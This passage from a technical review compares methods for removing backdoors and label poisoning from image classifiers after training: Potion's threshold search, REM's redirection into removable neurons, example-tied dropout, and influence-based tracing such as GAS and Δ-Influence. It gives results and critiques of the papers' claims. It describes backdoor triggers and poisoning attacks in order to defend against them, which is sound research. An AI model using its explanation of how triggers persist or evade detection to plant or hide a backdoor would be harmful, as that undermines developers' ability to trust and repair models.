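In the CIFAR tests in *Potion*, PTN with XLF restored accuracy on triggered images to an average of 93.72% of the level reached by a model retrained without any poison. SSD reached 83.41%, and retraining after removing only the identified images reached 40.68%. Clean accuracy fell by an average of 1.41 points with PTN and XLF, and by 5.68 points with SSD.

*Potion* describes the first figure as the share of poison removed, but the poisoned models already scored 18% before any repair, so the share of lost accuracy each method recovered is more informative. On CIFAR, PTN with XLF recovered about 92%, SSD 80% and retraining 28%.

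XLF differs from SSD in how it measures importance as well as in its search, so the search alone doesn't account for the improvement. LF uses the same search as XLF and healed almost as much, so most of the gain in healing over SSD doesn't depend on how XLF differs from LF. Some of that gain may still come from measuring importance without labels, which both LF and XLF do.

The next table shows the same calculation for Schoepf and colleagues' Vision Transformer tests on other data. The values are approximate because they come from the rounded averages.

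| Dataset and trigger | Lost accuracy recovered, PTN with XLF | Lost accuracy recovered, retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, fixed patch | 97% | 15% |
| Imagenette, moving patch | 95% | 20% |
| Imagenette, sine wave | 78% | 14% |
| ImageNet, fixed patch | 67% | 33% |
| ImageNet, sine wave | 43% | 38% |

The patch results on Imagenette are as good as those on CIFAR, even when the patch appears in a different corner each time, so the method doesn't depend on a trigger in one fixed position. The sine wave, which covers the whole image, is harder to remove. On ImageNet, PTN with XLF did only slightly better against it than retraining. The gap is probably wider when the list of poisoned images is incomplete, because the retraining averages include the case where the list is complete and retraining succeeds.

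On ImageNet with the fixed patch, PTN with XLF left about a third of the lost accuracy unrecovered but reduced clean accuracy by only 0.36 points. The search may have stopped too early, and a stronger edit might have recovered more with an acceptable loss of clean accuracy. The model may also have switched from the attacker's label to another wrong one. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so many wrong labels are possible, and the stopping rule doesn't distinguish them from the right one.

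With a single identified image, PTN with XLF healed 68.01% on CIFAR on average, whereas retraining without that image left the model almost unchanged. The PTN results varied widely between runs, and the stopping rule may explain some of the variation. Accuracy on one image can only be 0% or 100%, so the search stops as soon as that image gets a different label. If the trigger is weak on that image, the search stops while the backdoor still works on most others. If the image shows a real airplane, the search continues until the model misclassifies an airplane. Each image has less influence on when the search stops if 50 are identified.

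### When the stopping rule can fail

PTN works best when a backdoor disappears suddenly. If the trigger works through a few weights, accuracy on the identified set stays high until the search reaches them and then collapses. The exact value of $\rho$ then hardly matters. If accuracy falls from 95% to 5% in one step, the search stops there whether $\rho$ is 0.2 or 0.8. Goel and colleagues found a few very high importance ratios for the patch, which is consistent with a trigger that works through a few weights.

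If accuracy falls gradually, $\rho$ determines how strong the edit is. Suppose each step lowers accuracy on the identified set by ten points and clean accuracy by one. The developer then loses about three points of clean accuracy with $\rho$ at 0.8 and about nine with $\rho$ at 0.2. One would expect this pattern when the manipulation depends on many weights that ordinary images also use, as in interclass confusion. *Potion* tests only triggers, so it gives no direct evidence on how the search behaves with swapped labels.

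If the collapse is sudden, a large step may also select many unnecessary weights along with the important ones. LF's better CIFAR results with smaller steps are consistent with this. Smaller steps make the search take longer, but each step needs little compute once the importances are available.

The right value of $\rho$ also depends on how many triggered images already belonged to the target class. In CIFAR-10, about a tenth of randomly patched images are real airplanes, so a perfect repair lowers accuracy on the identified set to about 10%, which is below a limit of 20%. In a two-class dataset such as PCam, about half of the patched scans may already belong to the target class. A perfect repair would then lower accuracy only to about 50%, and a search with a limit of 20% would continue until it had damaged the model. All the datasets in *Potion* have at least ten classes. A developer who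 knew the true labels could exclude the target-class images from the measurement, but PTN's main advantage is that it doesn't need true labels.

Schoepf and colleagues designed their later method, REM, so that it would not need different settings for different kinds of corruption and discovery rates. PTN uses a fixed $\rho$ for a similar reason. The results suggest that this works well for patches on small image collections but less reliably elsewhere.

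Finally, PTN assumes that the identified images resemble the ones the developer missed. If the identified images contain only one of two triggers, PTN stops once that trigger fails, and the other may still work perfectly.

A random audit doesn't fully prevent this. Suppose 90% of the poisoned images have one trigger and 10% have another, and none of them originally belonged to the target class. A representative list of 50 would contain 45 images with the first trigger and five with the second. Once the first trigger stops working, accuracy on the identified set drops to 10%. With $\rho$ at 0.2, the search ends there, even if all five images with the second trigger still get the attacker's label. The developer could catch this by checking the images whose predictions haven't changed. If they share a pattern that the others lack, a second search on those five alone might remove the second trigger's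 effect.

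## Moving the corruption into parameters that can be removed

SSD and its successors work when the corruption depends on a few weights that clean images hardly use. This is true of a patch but not of randomly mislabelled images, and a developer may not know which kind of bad data is in the training set. In *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, published at ICLR 2026, Schoepf and colleagues argue that each earlier method works on only some kinds of corruption. Their method, REM, adds new neurons to the trained network, continues training so that the corruption moves into those neurons, and then deletes them.

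### A map of repair tasks

Schoepf and colleagues classify repair tasks along two axes, the discovery rate and the regularity of the corrupted samples. Their three test tasks, from least to most regular, are random mislabelling, interclass confusion and the white patch.

To measure regularity, they recommend the consistency score, which Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models*. The score separates samples that a model can get right by generalising from those it has to memorise. English verbs show the difference: a learner can guess "blinked" from other verbs but has to memorise "went". Applied to the manipulated set $S_m$, the score of a sample $x$ with recorded label $y$ is

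$$C(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{n}\,\mathbb{E}_{D\subseteq S_m,\,|D|=n}\Big[\Pr\big(f(x;\,D\setminus\{(x,y)\}) = y\big)\Big],$$

where $D$ is a random subset of $n$ manipulated samples and $f(x;D)$ is the answer that a model trained on $D$ gives for $x$. In words, one trains many models on other manipulated samples and counts how often they predict this sample's wrong label. The score averages the result over different values of $n$.

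Suppose the manipulated set contains 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. If the labels are random, the other 999 images don't help a model predict which of nine wrong labels a particular truck received, so the score stays near 11%. With the patch, every manipulated image is labeled "airplane", which a model can learn from very few examples, so the score is close to 100%. Interclass confusion, such as swapping the labels of cats and dogs, scores in between. The model has only two labels to choose from, so it is right about half the time at first and improves as it learns to tell the animals apart.

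Jiang and colleagues calculate that estimating the score directly for CIFAR-10 would require training more than two trillion models. They reduced this to 2,000 models at each of nine training-set sizes by testing every model on all the images it was not trained on. Schoepf and colleagues use these existing scores to support their ranking of the three tasks. The score is an imperfect measure of danger because images that all carry the same wrong label would score near 100% even without a trigger.

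### Where the earlier methods work and fail

The next table summarises the pattern that Schoepf and colleagues found for four methods.

| Method | Random mislabelling | Interclass confusion | Patch trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Declines gradually as the list gets shorter | Between the other two | Fails suddenly when the list is incomplete |
| Potion | Damages the model | Damages the model | Works well, even from short lists |
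| Gradient ascent | Poor | Poor | Better |
| Example-tied dropout | Works well | Helps considerably | Has almost no effect |

Retraining fails suddenly on the patch trigger because the model relearns it from a few missed images, whereas the damage from random labels grows only in proportion to the number missed.

The threshold search described earlier, which the benchmark calls Potion, suits the patch because only a few weights need weakening. The effects of random wrong labels are scattered across the network, so the search keeps weakening parameters until ordinary accuracy collapses. Schoepf and colleagues suspect that gradient ascent has the same difficulty, because erasing scattered information means changing many parameters that the model needs for other images.

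Example-tied dropout has the opposite pattern of success and failure, and it supplied the main idea for REM.

### Reserving neurons for individual samples

In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) investigated where a network stores the labels it has memorised. They trained a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 with random wrong labels on 10% of the images. For each of 2,000 images, they then switched off neurons, starting with the most important, until the network's prediction changed. In convolutional layers, they counted each channel, which detects one feature across the image, as a neuron. Changing the prediction took an average of 5.1 neurons for mislabelled images and 15.7 for clean ones. The important neurons were spread across many layers, so resetting a single layer would not have removed the memorised labels.

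They then used example-tied dropout to control where memorisation happens. Ordinary dropout switches off a random selection of neurons at each training step, which makes a network less dependent on any one neuron. Example-tied dropout instead divides each layer into shared neurons, which are always active, and reserved neurons. Each training image has a fixed, randomly chosen set of reserved neurons, which may overlap with other images' sets. A reserved neuron is active only when the network trains on an image whose set includes it. After training, the developer switches off all the reserved neurons.

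Suppose an image of a truck is mislabelled "frog". The network could learn this label in its shared neurons, but thousands of correctly labelled trucks train the same neurons and push their weights the other way. Maini and colleagues measured this conflict in an ordinary network, which learned the mislabelled images between epochs 10 and 30 of 50. For most of that period, the average gradient from these images pointed almost opposite to the average gradient from clean ones in every layer, with a cosine similarity below −0.75 (−1 means exactly opposite). The neurons reserved for this image train on far fewer images, so there is less training against the wrong label and the network tends to learn it there.

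On CIFAR-10, the network gave 99.3% of the mislabelled training images their wrong label while the reserved neurons were active, and 3.1% when they were switched off. Accuracy on test images rose from 79.3% to 82.7%. A network with ordinary dropout and one with most of its connections removed each learned more than 99% of the wrong labels, so having fewer active neurons doesn't explain the result.

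However, accuracy on clean training images fell from 99.9% to 90.8%. Most of the newly misclassified images were ambiguous, unusual or mislabelled in the original dataset. Giving the network more shared neurons reduces this loss but preserves more of the wrong labels. In one comparison, raising the shared portion from 10% to 60% of each layer increased accuracy on clean training images from 86.9% to 95.0%, but also increased the share of mislabelled images that kept their wrong label from 2.8% to 6.9%.

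A correctly labelled sample can still require memorisation if it is rare. *FairDropout* (2025) reports that, in a collection of celebrity photographs, images of minority groups were more prone to memorisation than others. The paper uses example-tied dropout to improve accuracy on such groups, so switching off reserved neurons does not necessarily harm that accuracy, but a developer should check whether it does.

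The method fails when the corruption is a trigger. With 1,000 patched images, changing one image's reserved neurons lowers the error only on that image and the few that share those neurons. Learning the patch in the shared neurons lowers the error on all 1,000 at once, and clean images don't counteract this learning because none has the patch. The network therefore learns the backdoor in the part that the developer keeps, as it would any other concept, such as the shape of a stop sign.

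Example-tied dropout also has to be in place before training starts, when the developer doesn't yet know that anything is wrong. It doesn't use an identified set, so its performance doesn't depend on the discovery rate.

### Adding neurons and weakening the corruption

REM starts from an ordinary trained network. Schoepf and colleagues write $\theta_{o_1}$ for its parameters and $\theta_{o_2}$ for the new ones. The procedure has four steps:

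1. Add new neurons with random parameters to the layers of the network.
2. Train the original part away from the identified samples' recorded labels.
3. Train on the whole dataset with both parts active, while steering the corruption into the new part.
4. Delete the new part.

The second step does not train on the retained set, because that would bring back the undiscovered corruption. Gradient ascent on the identified samples would also avoid the retained set, but it has no natural stopping point. Its updates remain just as large after the model stops predicting the wrong label, so the parameters keep changing and the model soon breaks down.

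Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) designed a remedy for this in *Negative Preference Optimization*, a method for making language models forget particular texts. They adapted it from preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) keeps only the rejected ones. If $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to the answer it should forget, and $p_0$ is the probability that it gave before unlearning, the method minimises

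$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{S_f}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_0(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right],$$

where $\beta$ controls how soon the push weakens. Differentiating this shows that each update is an ordinary gradient-ascent step multiplied by

$$\frac{2\,p_\theta^{\,\beta}}{p_\theta^{\,\beta} + p_0^{\,\beta}}.$$

The multiplier is 1 at the start and approaches 0 as the model forgets. With $\beta = 1$ and an initial probability of 0.99, it falls to 0.18 when the probability reaches 0.1 and to 0.02 when the probability reaches 0.01. Zhang and colleagues prove in a simplified model that NPO leads to collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent does. In a test with biographies of 200 fictitious authors, methods that used NPO were the first to give reasonable results when a language model had to forget half of the data or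 more.

REM applies the same formula to a classifier's error instead of its probabilities. The error on a sample is $L = -\log p$, so it rises as the model assigns less probability to the recorded label. With $\beta = 1$, the value in all the REM experiments, the multiplier becomes $2/(L + L_0)$, where $L_0$ is the error before unlearning. When the probability has fallen from 0.99 to 0.1, this multiplier is about 0.87, compared with 0.18 in the original NPO and 1 in gradient ascent. The change therefore makes NPO behave more like gradient ascent once the model has begun to forget.

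As a further safeguard, REM uses a stopping rule from Potion and ends the second step once the model gives fewer than 20% of the identified samples their recorded label. By then the original part has lost most of the corruption, but also some accuracy on clean images.

### Steering the corruption into the new part

Repairing that accuracy requires clean images, and the developer can't separate them from the undiscovered corruption. REM therefore trains on everything, including the identified samples with their wrong labels. Every image passes through the whole original part of the network and a fixed selection of the new neurons, called its mask. Each image in the retained set has its own random mask, as in example-tied dropout, but all the identified samples share one mask. In the main experiments, a mask contains 20% of the new neurons.

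Write $L_{1+2}$ for the error with both parts active and $L_1$ for the error of the original part alone. A superscript 0 marks the error of the reference copy that REM saves for comparison. Written as a quantity to minimise, the objective is

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\left(\frac{L_{1+2}(S_{tr})}{L^{0}_{1+2}(S_{tr})}\right)^{\beta}\right) \;-\; \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\left(\frac{L_{1}(S_f)}{L^{0}_{1}(S_f)}\right)^{\beta}\right).$$

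(The paper prints the formula with the opposite sign, which describes a quantity to maximise.)

The redirection term, before the minus sign, falls as the combined network gets better at predicting the recorded labels of the whole training set, whether or not those labels are correct. The removal term, after the minus sign, rewards the original part for continuing to mispredict the recorded labels of the identified samples. The network can satisfy both terms only by storing the identified corruption in the new neurons.

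The undiscovered corruption should also move into the new neurons. Suppose the developer has found 500 of 1,000 patched images, and a layer has 100 new neurons. The shared mask contains 20 of these neurons, which quickly learn the link between the patch and "airplane" because all 500 identified images use them. A patched truck that the developer missed has its own random mask of 20 neurons, about four of which are also in the shared mask. Those four already respond to the patch, so the combined network predicts "airplane" with little error, and the training step changes the original part very little. If the original part did begin to learn the patch, its predictions for the 500 identified images would also move towards "airplane", and the removal term would push them back.

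A clean truck image also uses about four of the shared neurons, but it has no patch to activate the link, so it helps restore the original part's ability to recognise trucks.

With random mislabelling, the identified samples have nothing in common with the missed ones, so neither the shared mask nor the removal term helps much. The individual masks can still help, because a missed truck labelled "frog" has its own neurons to store the error. But the original network memorised the wrong label during ordinary training, and the third step has to remove it. This probably explains why, when few mislabelled samples are identified, REM heals more random labels if it starts from a network trained with example-tied dropout, whose reserved neurons it uses instead of adding new ones.

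### Results on the benchmark

Schoepf and colleagues tested the methods with a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and a small Vision Transformer on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. In each experiment they corrupted 1,000 training samples, and they ran each of the three tasks at ten discovery rates from 10% to 100%. They kept REM's settings the same throughout and limited the unlearning methods to ten epochs of training, a quarter of the original training.

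They measured healing as accuracy on the manipulated training samples, judged against the correct labels. Most other studies in this field use unseen test images, but random mislabelling hardly affects accuracy on those. They then multiplied healing by clean test accuracy, so a method must do well on both to score well. A perfect repair would score only about 80 on CIFAR-10, because a network that classifies 90% of clean images correctly will probably do no better on the manipulated ones after healing.

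The table shows averages over all three tasks and all ten discovery rates. The networks in the main experiments had half the standard capacity so that REM could add the other half. The "full network" column gives results for networks of standard size.

| Method | Healing, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Combined score, CIFAR-10 | Combined score, full network | Combined score, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
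| REM | 81.16 | 90.54 | 73.40 | 59.65 | 73.27 |
| REM after example-tied dropout | 83.26 | 88.05 | 73.19 | not given | 72.80 |
| NPO alone | 64.84 | 87.59 | 56.40 | 47.20 | 65.62 |
| Gradient ascent | 63.98 | 86.97 | 55.50 | 44.20 | 67.14 |
| Example-tied dropout alone | 56.97 | 88.00 | 50.11 | not given | 51.41 |
| Retraining | 53.61 | 90.46 | 48.52 | 40.41 | 56.36 |
| Fine-tuning | 49.08 | 90.69 | 44.51 | 35.53 | 54.07 |
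| Scrub | 47.09 | 90.71 | 42.69 | 24.63 | 55.29 |
| Bad Teacher | 46.17 | 90.23 | 41.60 | 28.37 | 52.40 |
| Potion | 49.39 | 53.06 | 36.16 | 37.13 | ran out of memory |
| No unlearning | 35.33 | 89.94 | 31.72 | 13.78 | 51.02 |

REM had the highest combined score in every setting, and on CIFAR-10 it lost no clean accuracy. It took 10.7% of the original training time, compared with 14.0% for Scrub, 9.1% for Potion and 0.2% for gradient ascent. The third step takes almost all of REM's time, because the second step uses only the identified samples.

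Gradient ascent did better than most of the newer methods, which surprised the researchers because earlier comparisons had left it out as too weak. It scored nearly the same as NPO, probably because both used the 20% stopping rule and so stopped before a collapse could begin. In the paper's own figures, example-tied dropout alone scored below both NPO and gradient ascent, although the text describes it as better than all earlier unlearning methods on this measure.

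On SVHN, the Vision Transformer did not learn most of the random and swapped labels, even without any repair. Its average healing of 59% is about what it would score if it labelled 85% of the samples correctly in those two tasks and almost none of the patched ones. The SVHN comparison therefore largely tests trigger removal. Gradient ascent healed 80.28% on SVHN and REM 84.67%, a much smaller lead for REM than on CIFAR-10.

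Another test used Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, with 100 corrupted samples. The networks had 90% of the standard capacity and were trained with example-tied dropout. REM scored 61.41, Scrub 55.02, retraining 50.14 and no unlearning 35.53. Because so few samples were corrupted, less poison remained to undo the other methods' repairs. The result also indicates that REM can work with a fairly small removable part.

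### Which parts of REM matter

Schoepf and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment without one or both parts of the third step. When they left out redirection, they fine-tuned on the retained set instead. Removing both parts leaves only NPO.

| Redirection | Removal term | Healing | Clean accuracy | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 81.16 | 90.54 | 73.40 |
| Yes | No | 78.94 | 90.55 | 71.38 |
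| No, fine-tuning instead | Yes | 77.31 | 90.39 | 69.82 |
| No | No | 64.84 | 87.59 | 56.40 |

The REM paper calls redirection essential, but the averages support a weaker claim. REM beats NPO alone by 17.0 points, of which fine-tuning with the removal term accounts for 13.4 and redirection adds the other 3.6. The effects of the two components seem to overlap much of the time. The removal term keeps a trigger out of the original part of the model even without a special path for it, and redirection draws the trigger away even without the removal term. Redirection could still be decisive at particular points on the map, such as the patch at low discovery rates, without raising the overall average much.

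When the network was trained with example-tied dropout, leaving out the removal term made almost no difference (73.69, compared with 73.19 for the full method).

In a separate test of where the corruption went, the researchers poisoned images with the patch, gave REM half of them, and tracked the network over five epochs. The original part of the network gave the attacker's label to 99.0% of the poisoned images at the start and about 10% by the end. With the added neurons active, the network still produced the attacker's label, so the backdoor had moved into the part that REM deletes.

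This is good evidence that redirection happens, at least for a patch. It doesn't establish healing by itself, because random guessing and a perfect repair could both produce a figure of about 10%. The healing scores are better evidence that the repaired network usually predicts the correct label.

### Single tasks, network size and amount of poison

An average over 30 combinations of task and discovery rate can hide complete failures. Potion averages 49.39% healing and 53.06% clean accuracy. If the two varied independently, their product would average about 26%, but it averages 36.16%. The runs that healed the model must therefore mostly be the ones that preserved clean accuracy, while the others lost both. Potion does well on some combinations and badly on others, so its averages don't describe a typical run.

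REM is steadier, though its results also vary. The standard error of its average healing on CIFAR-10 is 1.62 points. If the average covers 90 runs (three tasks, ten discovery rates and three random seeds), the standard deviation between runs is about 15 points, so some runs must have fallen well short of 81%. For random mislabelling at a discovery rate of 0.5, the three runs healed 75% to 77% of the samples. When REM started from a network trained with example-tied dropout, the standard deviation was about nine points.

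The size of the original network matters as much as the choice of method. A half-capacity network memorises fewer wrong labels, which is why the score without unlearning is 31.72 at half capacity and only 13.78 at full capacity. REM's score drops from 73.40 at half capacity to 59.65 at full capacity, where it still led the other methods by more than 12 points. The full-capacity score may be the more realistic one, because a developer who discovers bad data after training usually can't go back and choose a smaller network. REM needs memory for the added neurons while it runs, but the repaired network is no larger than the original.

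Potion's low ranking may depend on details of the experiment. When the researchers repeated the CIFAR-10 tests with masks a quarter of the size, REM scored 76.38 and Potion scored 67.68, almost double its score in the main table. Masks can affect Potion only if the network used them during its original training, so these networks had probably trained with example-tied dropout. That would not explain the whole increase, because Potion scored only 51.30 after example-tied dropout with the larger masks. The paper describes the results as stable across mask sizes, which is true of REM but not of Potion.

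The results with smaller masks suggest that the removal term and the individual masks contribute more than overlap between masks to moving undiscovered poison out of the original part. With 100 new neurons in a layer and five in each mask, a missed sample's mask would usually have no neuron in common with the shared one. If overlap were the main reason that the poison moves, REM should have scored much lower with these masks, but its score was no lower.

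The map also leaves out the amount of corruption, which was 2% of the images in the CIFAR-10 experiments. *Subtract the Corruption* (2025), which proposes a repair method that doesn't need the training data, tested Potion on triggers with 2%, 10% and 20% of the images poisoned. On CIFAR-10 with 2% poisoned, Potion reduced the poison success rate from 100% to 2.3% and kept clean accuracy at 95.3%. With 10% poisoned, clean accuracy fell to 18.2% on CIFAR-10 but stayed at 79.4% on CIFAR-100. Potion can therefore fail even on high-regularity corruption, the region of the map where it is strongest, and other methods may also behave differently when more of the training data is poisoned.

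All the REM results come from the method's designers, and the networks and images are small. Schoepf and colleagues consider REM highly likely to work at larger scales because other researchers have used a form of example-tied dropout while training language models, to stop them from memorising passages word for word. That work shows that reserved neurons can work in a larger model, but memorised passages are a low-regularity problem. It leaves open the harder question of whether a backdoor in such a model would move into neurons added after training.

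REM also performs worse than an ideal version in which every corrupted sample is identified and given the shared mask. The researchers attribute the gap to the random masks, which send missed samples through the shared neurons only by chance. In a related experiment, they trained a network from scratch and gave every corrupted sample the same reserved neurons. Those neurons captured even the patch, which ordinary example-tied dropout can't do. The removable part can therefore hold a backdoor well when the developer knows which samples to send there, so finding more of the missed samples should improve REM too.

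## Tracing the unidentified samples from a known failure

A developer with an incomplete list of poisoned samples can also try to find the rest and then retrain without them. The search can start from the identified samples or from a single input that the deployed model gets wrong, such as a stop sign that it classifies as a speed-limit sign.

### The argument that the search may fail

Goel and colleagues think such a search may be impossible if the identified set is small and the manipulation is subtle. They rely on a lower bound from a 2012 textbook by Schapire and Freund. Lower bounds of this kind concern a learner that chooses one rule from a family after seeing some labelled examples. Any learning method will often make large errors for some rule in the family and some distribution of data, unless the number of examples is roughly proportional to the family's complexity.

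Suppose the developer wants to separate poisoned CIFAR images from clean ones by comparing a weighted sum of each image's 3,072 pixel values with a threshold. Such rules can produce every possible labelling of up to 3,073 suitably placed images. Many different rules will therefore fit all 500 examples and still disagree about the remaining images.

The bound guarantees that a hard case exists for every method, but a particular attack may not be one. A developer who guesses that the trigger is a small patch in a fixed place has far fewer rules to consider and may need only a few examples. The bound also applies only to learning from labelled examples. The developer also has the trained model, which has already learned the link between trigger and label from all the poisoned samples, including the ones nobody has found. Tracing methods use this extra information, so only experiments can show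 how well they work.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a model's error on one test input would change if a particular training sample were removed. Measuring this directly would require retraining the model once per sample, or 50,000 times for CIFAR-10. In 2017, Koh and Liang showed how to approximate the change from the trained model, without retraining.

Write $L(z;\theta)$ for the error on a sample $z$, $n$ for the number of training samples and $H$ for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training error. At the end of training, the gradients of all the samples should cancel out. Removing sample $z_i$ upsets this balance, and the parameters move to a new minimum, which is about $\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i;\theta)$ away. Multiplying this shift by the gradient for the test input $z_{te}$ gives the estimated change in its error:

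$$I(z_i, z_{te}) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z_{te};\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z_i;\theta).$$

The influence calculation uses the label the model predicted for the test input, even if that label is wrong. A positive value means that removing the training sample would make this prediction less likely. If a model classifies a patched truck as an airplane, the patched training images should have high positive influence.

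The calculation is difficult for neural networks. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, so its Hessian has more than 100 trillion entries, and researchers have to use approximations such as EK-FAC. The derivation also assumes that the error has a single, bowl-shaped minimum, which isn't true of neural networks. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2021) used influence functions to find patched images in CIFAR-10. Precision (the share of flagged images that were poisoned) and recall (the share of poisoned images that were flagged) were both below 69%. On ImageNet, the computation timed out after 15 days on four GPUs.

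### Why influence estimates miss well-learned poison

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, found that standard influence estimators can miss the training samples responsible for a prediction. They trained networks to distinguish frogs from airplanes using 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, and added 150 pictures of handwritten zeros labelled "airplane". Networks trained without the zeros classified new zeros almost at random, while networks trained with them always predicted "airplane", so the 150 pictures were responsible. But none of the four standard estimators they tried consistently ranked these pictures among the five most influential training samples.

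This happens because samples that the network has learned well have tiny gradients, a weakness that also affects SSD's measure of importance. The error on the zeros was usually several orders of magnitude smaller than the error on the photographs, so the estimators assigned the zeros little importance.

Hammoudeh and Lowd's solution is to divide each gradient by its length, so that only its direction counts. Their best method, gradient aggregated similarity (GAS), compares directions at several checkpoints saved during training:

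$$\mathrm{GAS}(z_i, z_{te}) = \sum_{t} \frac{\eta_t}{b}\,\cos\!\big(\nabla L(z_i;\theta_t),\, \nabla L(z_{te};\theta_t)\big),$$

where $\theta_t$ are the parameters at checkpoint $t$, $\eta_t$ is the learning rate and $b$ is the batch size. In the experiment with the zeros, this method ranked the poisoned images far better than the standard estimators did. It requires the developer to have kept copies of the model from different stages of training.

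The repair procedure removes the training samples with unusually high influence on the misclassified input, retrains the model, and repeats until the model no longer gives that input the attacker's label. In a backdoor experiment with 150 poisoned images among 10,000, this removed an average of 87.6% of the poisoned images (about 131) and 0.5% of the clean ones (about 49). Because the procedure runs until the starting input is fixed, its effect on other triggered inputs is more informative. On those inputs, the attack's success rate fell from 90.5% to 11.9%, and in a speech-recognition experiment it fell from 100% to 4.7%.

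### Comparing the failure with altered copies

Δ-Influence, the 2024 method by Li and colleagues, uses the ordinary influence function, approximated with EK-FAC, but looks at how the influence changes when the test input changes. It needs one misclassified test input and works as follows:

1. Compute the influence of every training sample on the model's wrong prediction.
2. Make an altered copy of the test input by giving it a random label and applying a common image edit, such as a blur, a rotation or a change of colour.
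3. Compute the influence of every training sample on the altered copy and subtract the original influence.
4. Repeat this with other random alterations, and flag the training samples whose influence drops sharply under nearly all of them.

With $g_j$ for the $j$-th alteration, the change for training sample $z_i$ is

$$\Delta I_{ij} = I\big(z_i,\, g_j(z_{te})\big) - I(z_i, z_{te}).$$

The method flags the sample if $\Delta I_{ij}$ is below a threshold $\tau$ for all but a few alterations. In most experiments, allowing one exception worked well. (The paper prints the influence formula with a minus sign, but the drops that it describes match the sign used here.)

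In the patched truck example, the patched training images strongly support the prediction "airplane". If the altered copy has the label "frog", the same images count against that label, so their influence falls from positive to negative. A clean horse image has little to do with either label, and its influence changes little or in no consistent direction. Clean airplane images are harder to tell apart from the poison because they also support "airplane" over "frog", and they probably account for many of the false alarms.

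The method needs to change both the image and the label. Against the frequency trigger on CIFAR-10, changing only the label found every poisoned image, but only 6.3% of the flagged images were poisoned. Changing only the image raised this precision to 28.9% but found just 26.4% of the poisoned images. Changing both found every poisoned image with a precision of 13.3%.

### Results and the cost of false alarms

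Li and colleagues tested Δ-Influence on a ResNet-18 with three attacks: the patch, the frequency trigger and Witches' Brew. They poisoned 500 images in CIFAR-10 and 125 in CIFAR-100, except that the patch needed 350 in CIFAR-100 to be effective. After retraining without the flagged images, the poison success rate was below 5% in all six combinations of attack and dataset.

They compared it with five other detectors. Activation clustering divides each class into two groups according to the activity in the network's last hidden layer and removes the smaller group. Spectral signatures uses the same layer and flags samples that lie far from the rest along the main direction of variation. The frequency detector checks for the high-frequency traces that Zeng and colleagues found in most triggers. EK-FAC and TRAK flag samples with high estimated influence on the misclassified input. Activation clustering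 and EK-FAC did best of the five, each succeeding in three of the six cases.

The table shows the share of poisoned CIFAR-10 images that each method found and the approximate number of images it flagged, calculated from the published precision.

| Method | Frequency trigger | Patch | Witches' Brew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Δ-Influence | 100%, 3,760 flagged | 99.1%, 2,800 flagged | 19.4%, 2,900 flagged |
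| EK-FAC | 100%, 17,000 flagged | 67.1%, 12,000 flagged | 17.4%, 11,000 flagged |
| TRAK | 70.6%, 25,000 flagged | 93.6%, 25,000 flagged | 49.8%, 25,000 flagged |
| Activation clustering | 99.1%, 23,000 flagged | 94.9%, 22,000 flagged | 93.4%, 22,000 flagged |
| Spectral signatures | 88.3%, 34,000 flagged | 88.3%, 12,000 flagged | 96.8%, 35,000 flagged |
| Frequency detector | 3.2%, 4,000 flagged | 72.3%, 4,500 flagged | 93.6%, 4,600 flagged |

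For the frequency trigger, a precision of 13.3% means that Δ-Influence flagged $500/0.133 \approx 3{,}760$ images to catch the 500 poisoned ones. The other 3,260 were clean, so retraining without the flagged set discards about 6.6% of the good data. EK-FAC also caught all 500 but flagged about a third of the training set. Li and colleagues report that Δ-Influence always had the highest precision, but their own figures for CIFAR-10 with Witches' Brew show a precision of 10.2% for the frequency detector and 3.3% for Δ-Influence.

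Removing a few thousand clean images reduced test accuracy only modestly. In the Witches' Brew experiment on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 91.0% after retraining without the flagged set, compared with 92.2% in a run that removed about 400 poisoned images and no clean ones.

A developer could also inspect the flagged images and return the clean ones. Checking 3,760 images is much less work than checking the roughly 40,000 needed to reach a discovery rate of 0.8 by random audit. Inspection would work for the patch and the frequency trigger, where the poisoned images have wrong labels, but not for Witches' Brew.

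The results are probably somewhat optimistic. For each method, Li and colleagues chose the threshold that best balanced poison found against false alarms on a validation set. A developer who doesn't know which samples are poisoned can't measure that balance. The main results are also poison success rates, which don't directly measure healing, although healing is likely when the model is retrained on data with almost no poison left.

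The method also removed all three attacks on Imagenette, where the researchers tested the effect of having several misclassified inputs. For the patch, precision rose from 49.0% with one input to 66.7% with five, but ten gave almost no further improvement. Accuracy after retraining stayed near 80%. The extra inputs helped EK-FAC more, raising its accuracy from 68.7% with one input to 77.8% with the combined results from ten.

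### How much of the poison the developer must find

Li and colleagues found that the frequency trigger survives unless the developer removes nearly all the poisoned images. They consider the patch easier, and report that its attack success rate falls as a method finds more of the poisoned images. Δ-Influence missed only about five of the 500 patched images in CIFAR-10 and 11 of the 350 in CIFAR-100, so its success against the patch doesn't show that identifying far fewer would be enough.

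The results for Witches' Brew were very different. On CIFAR-10, Δ-Influence found only 19.4% of the poisoned images, about 97 of 500, but retraining without the flagged set reduced the poison success rate to 0%. After retraining without the 403 poisoned images it had missed, the attack still succeeded every time. On CIFAR-100, the method found 62.4% of the poisoned images, and removing those again stopped the attack, while removing only the missed ones did not.

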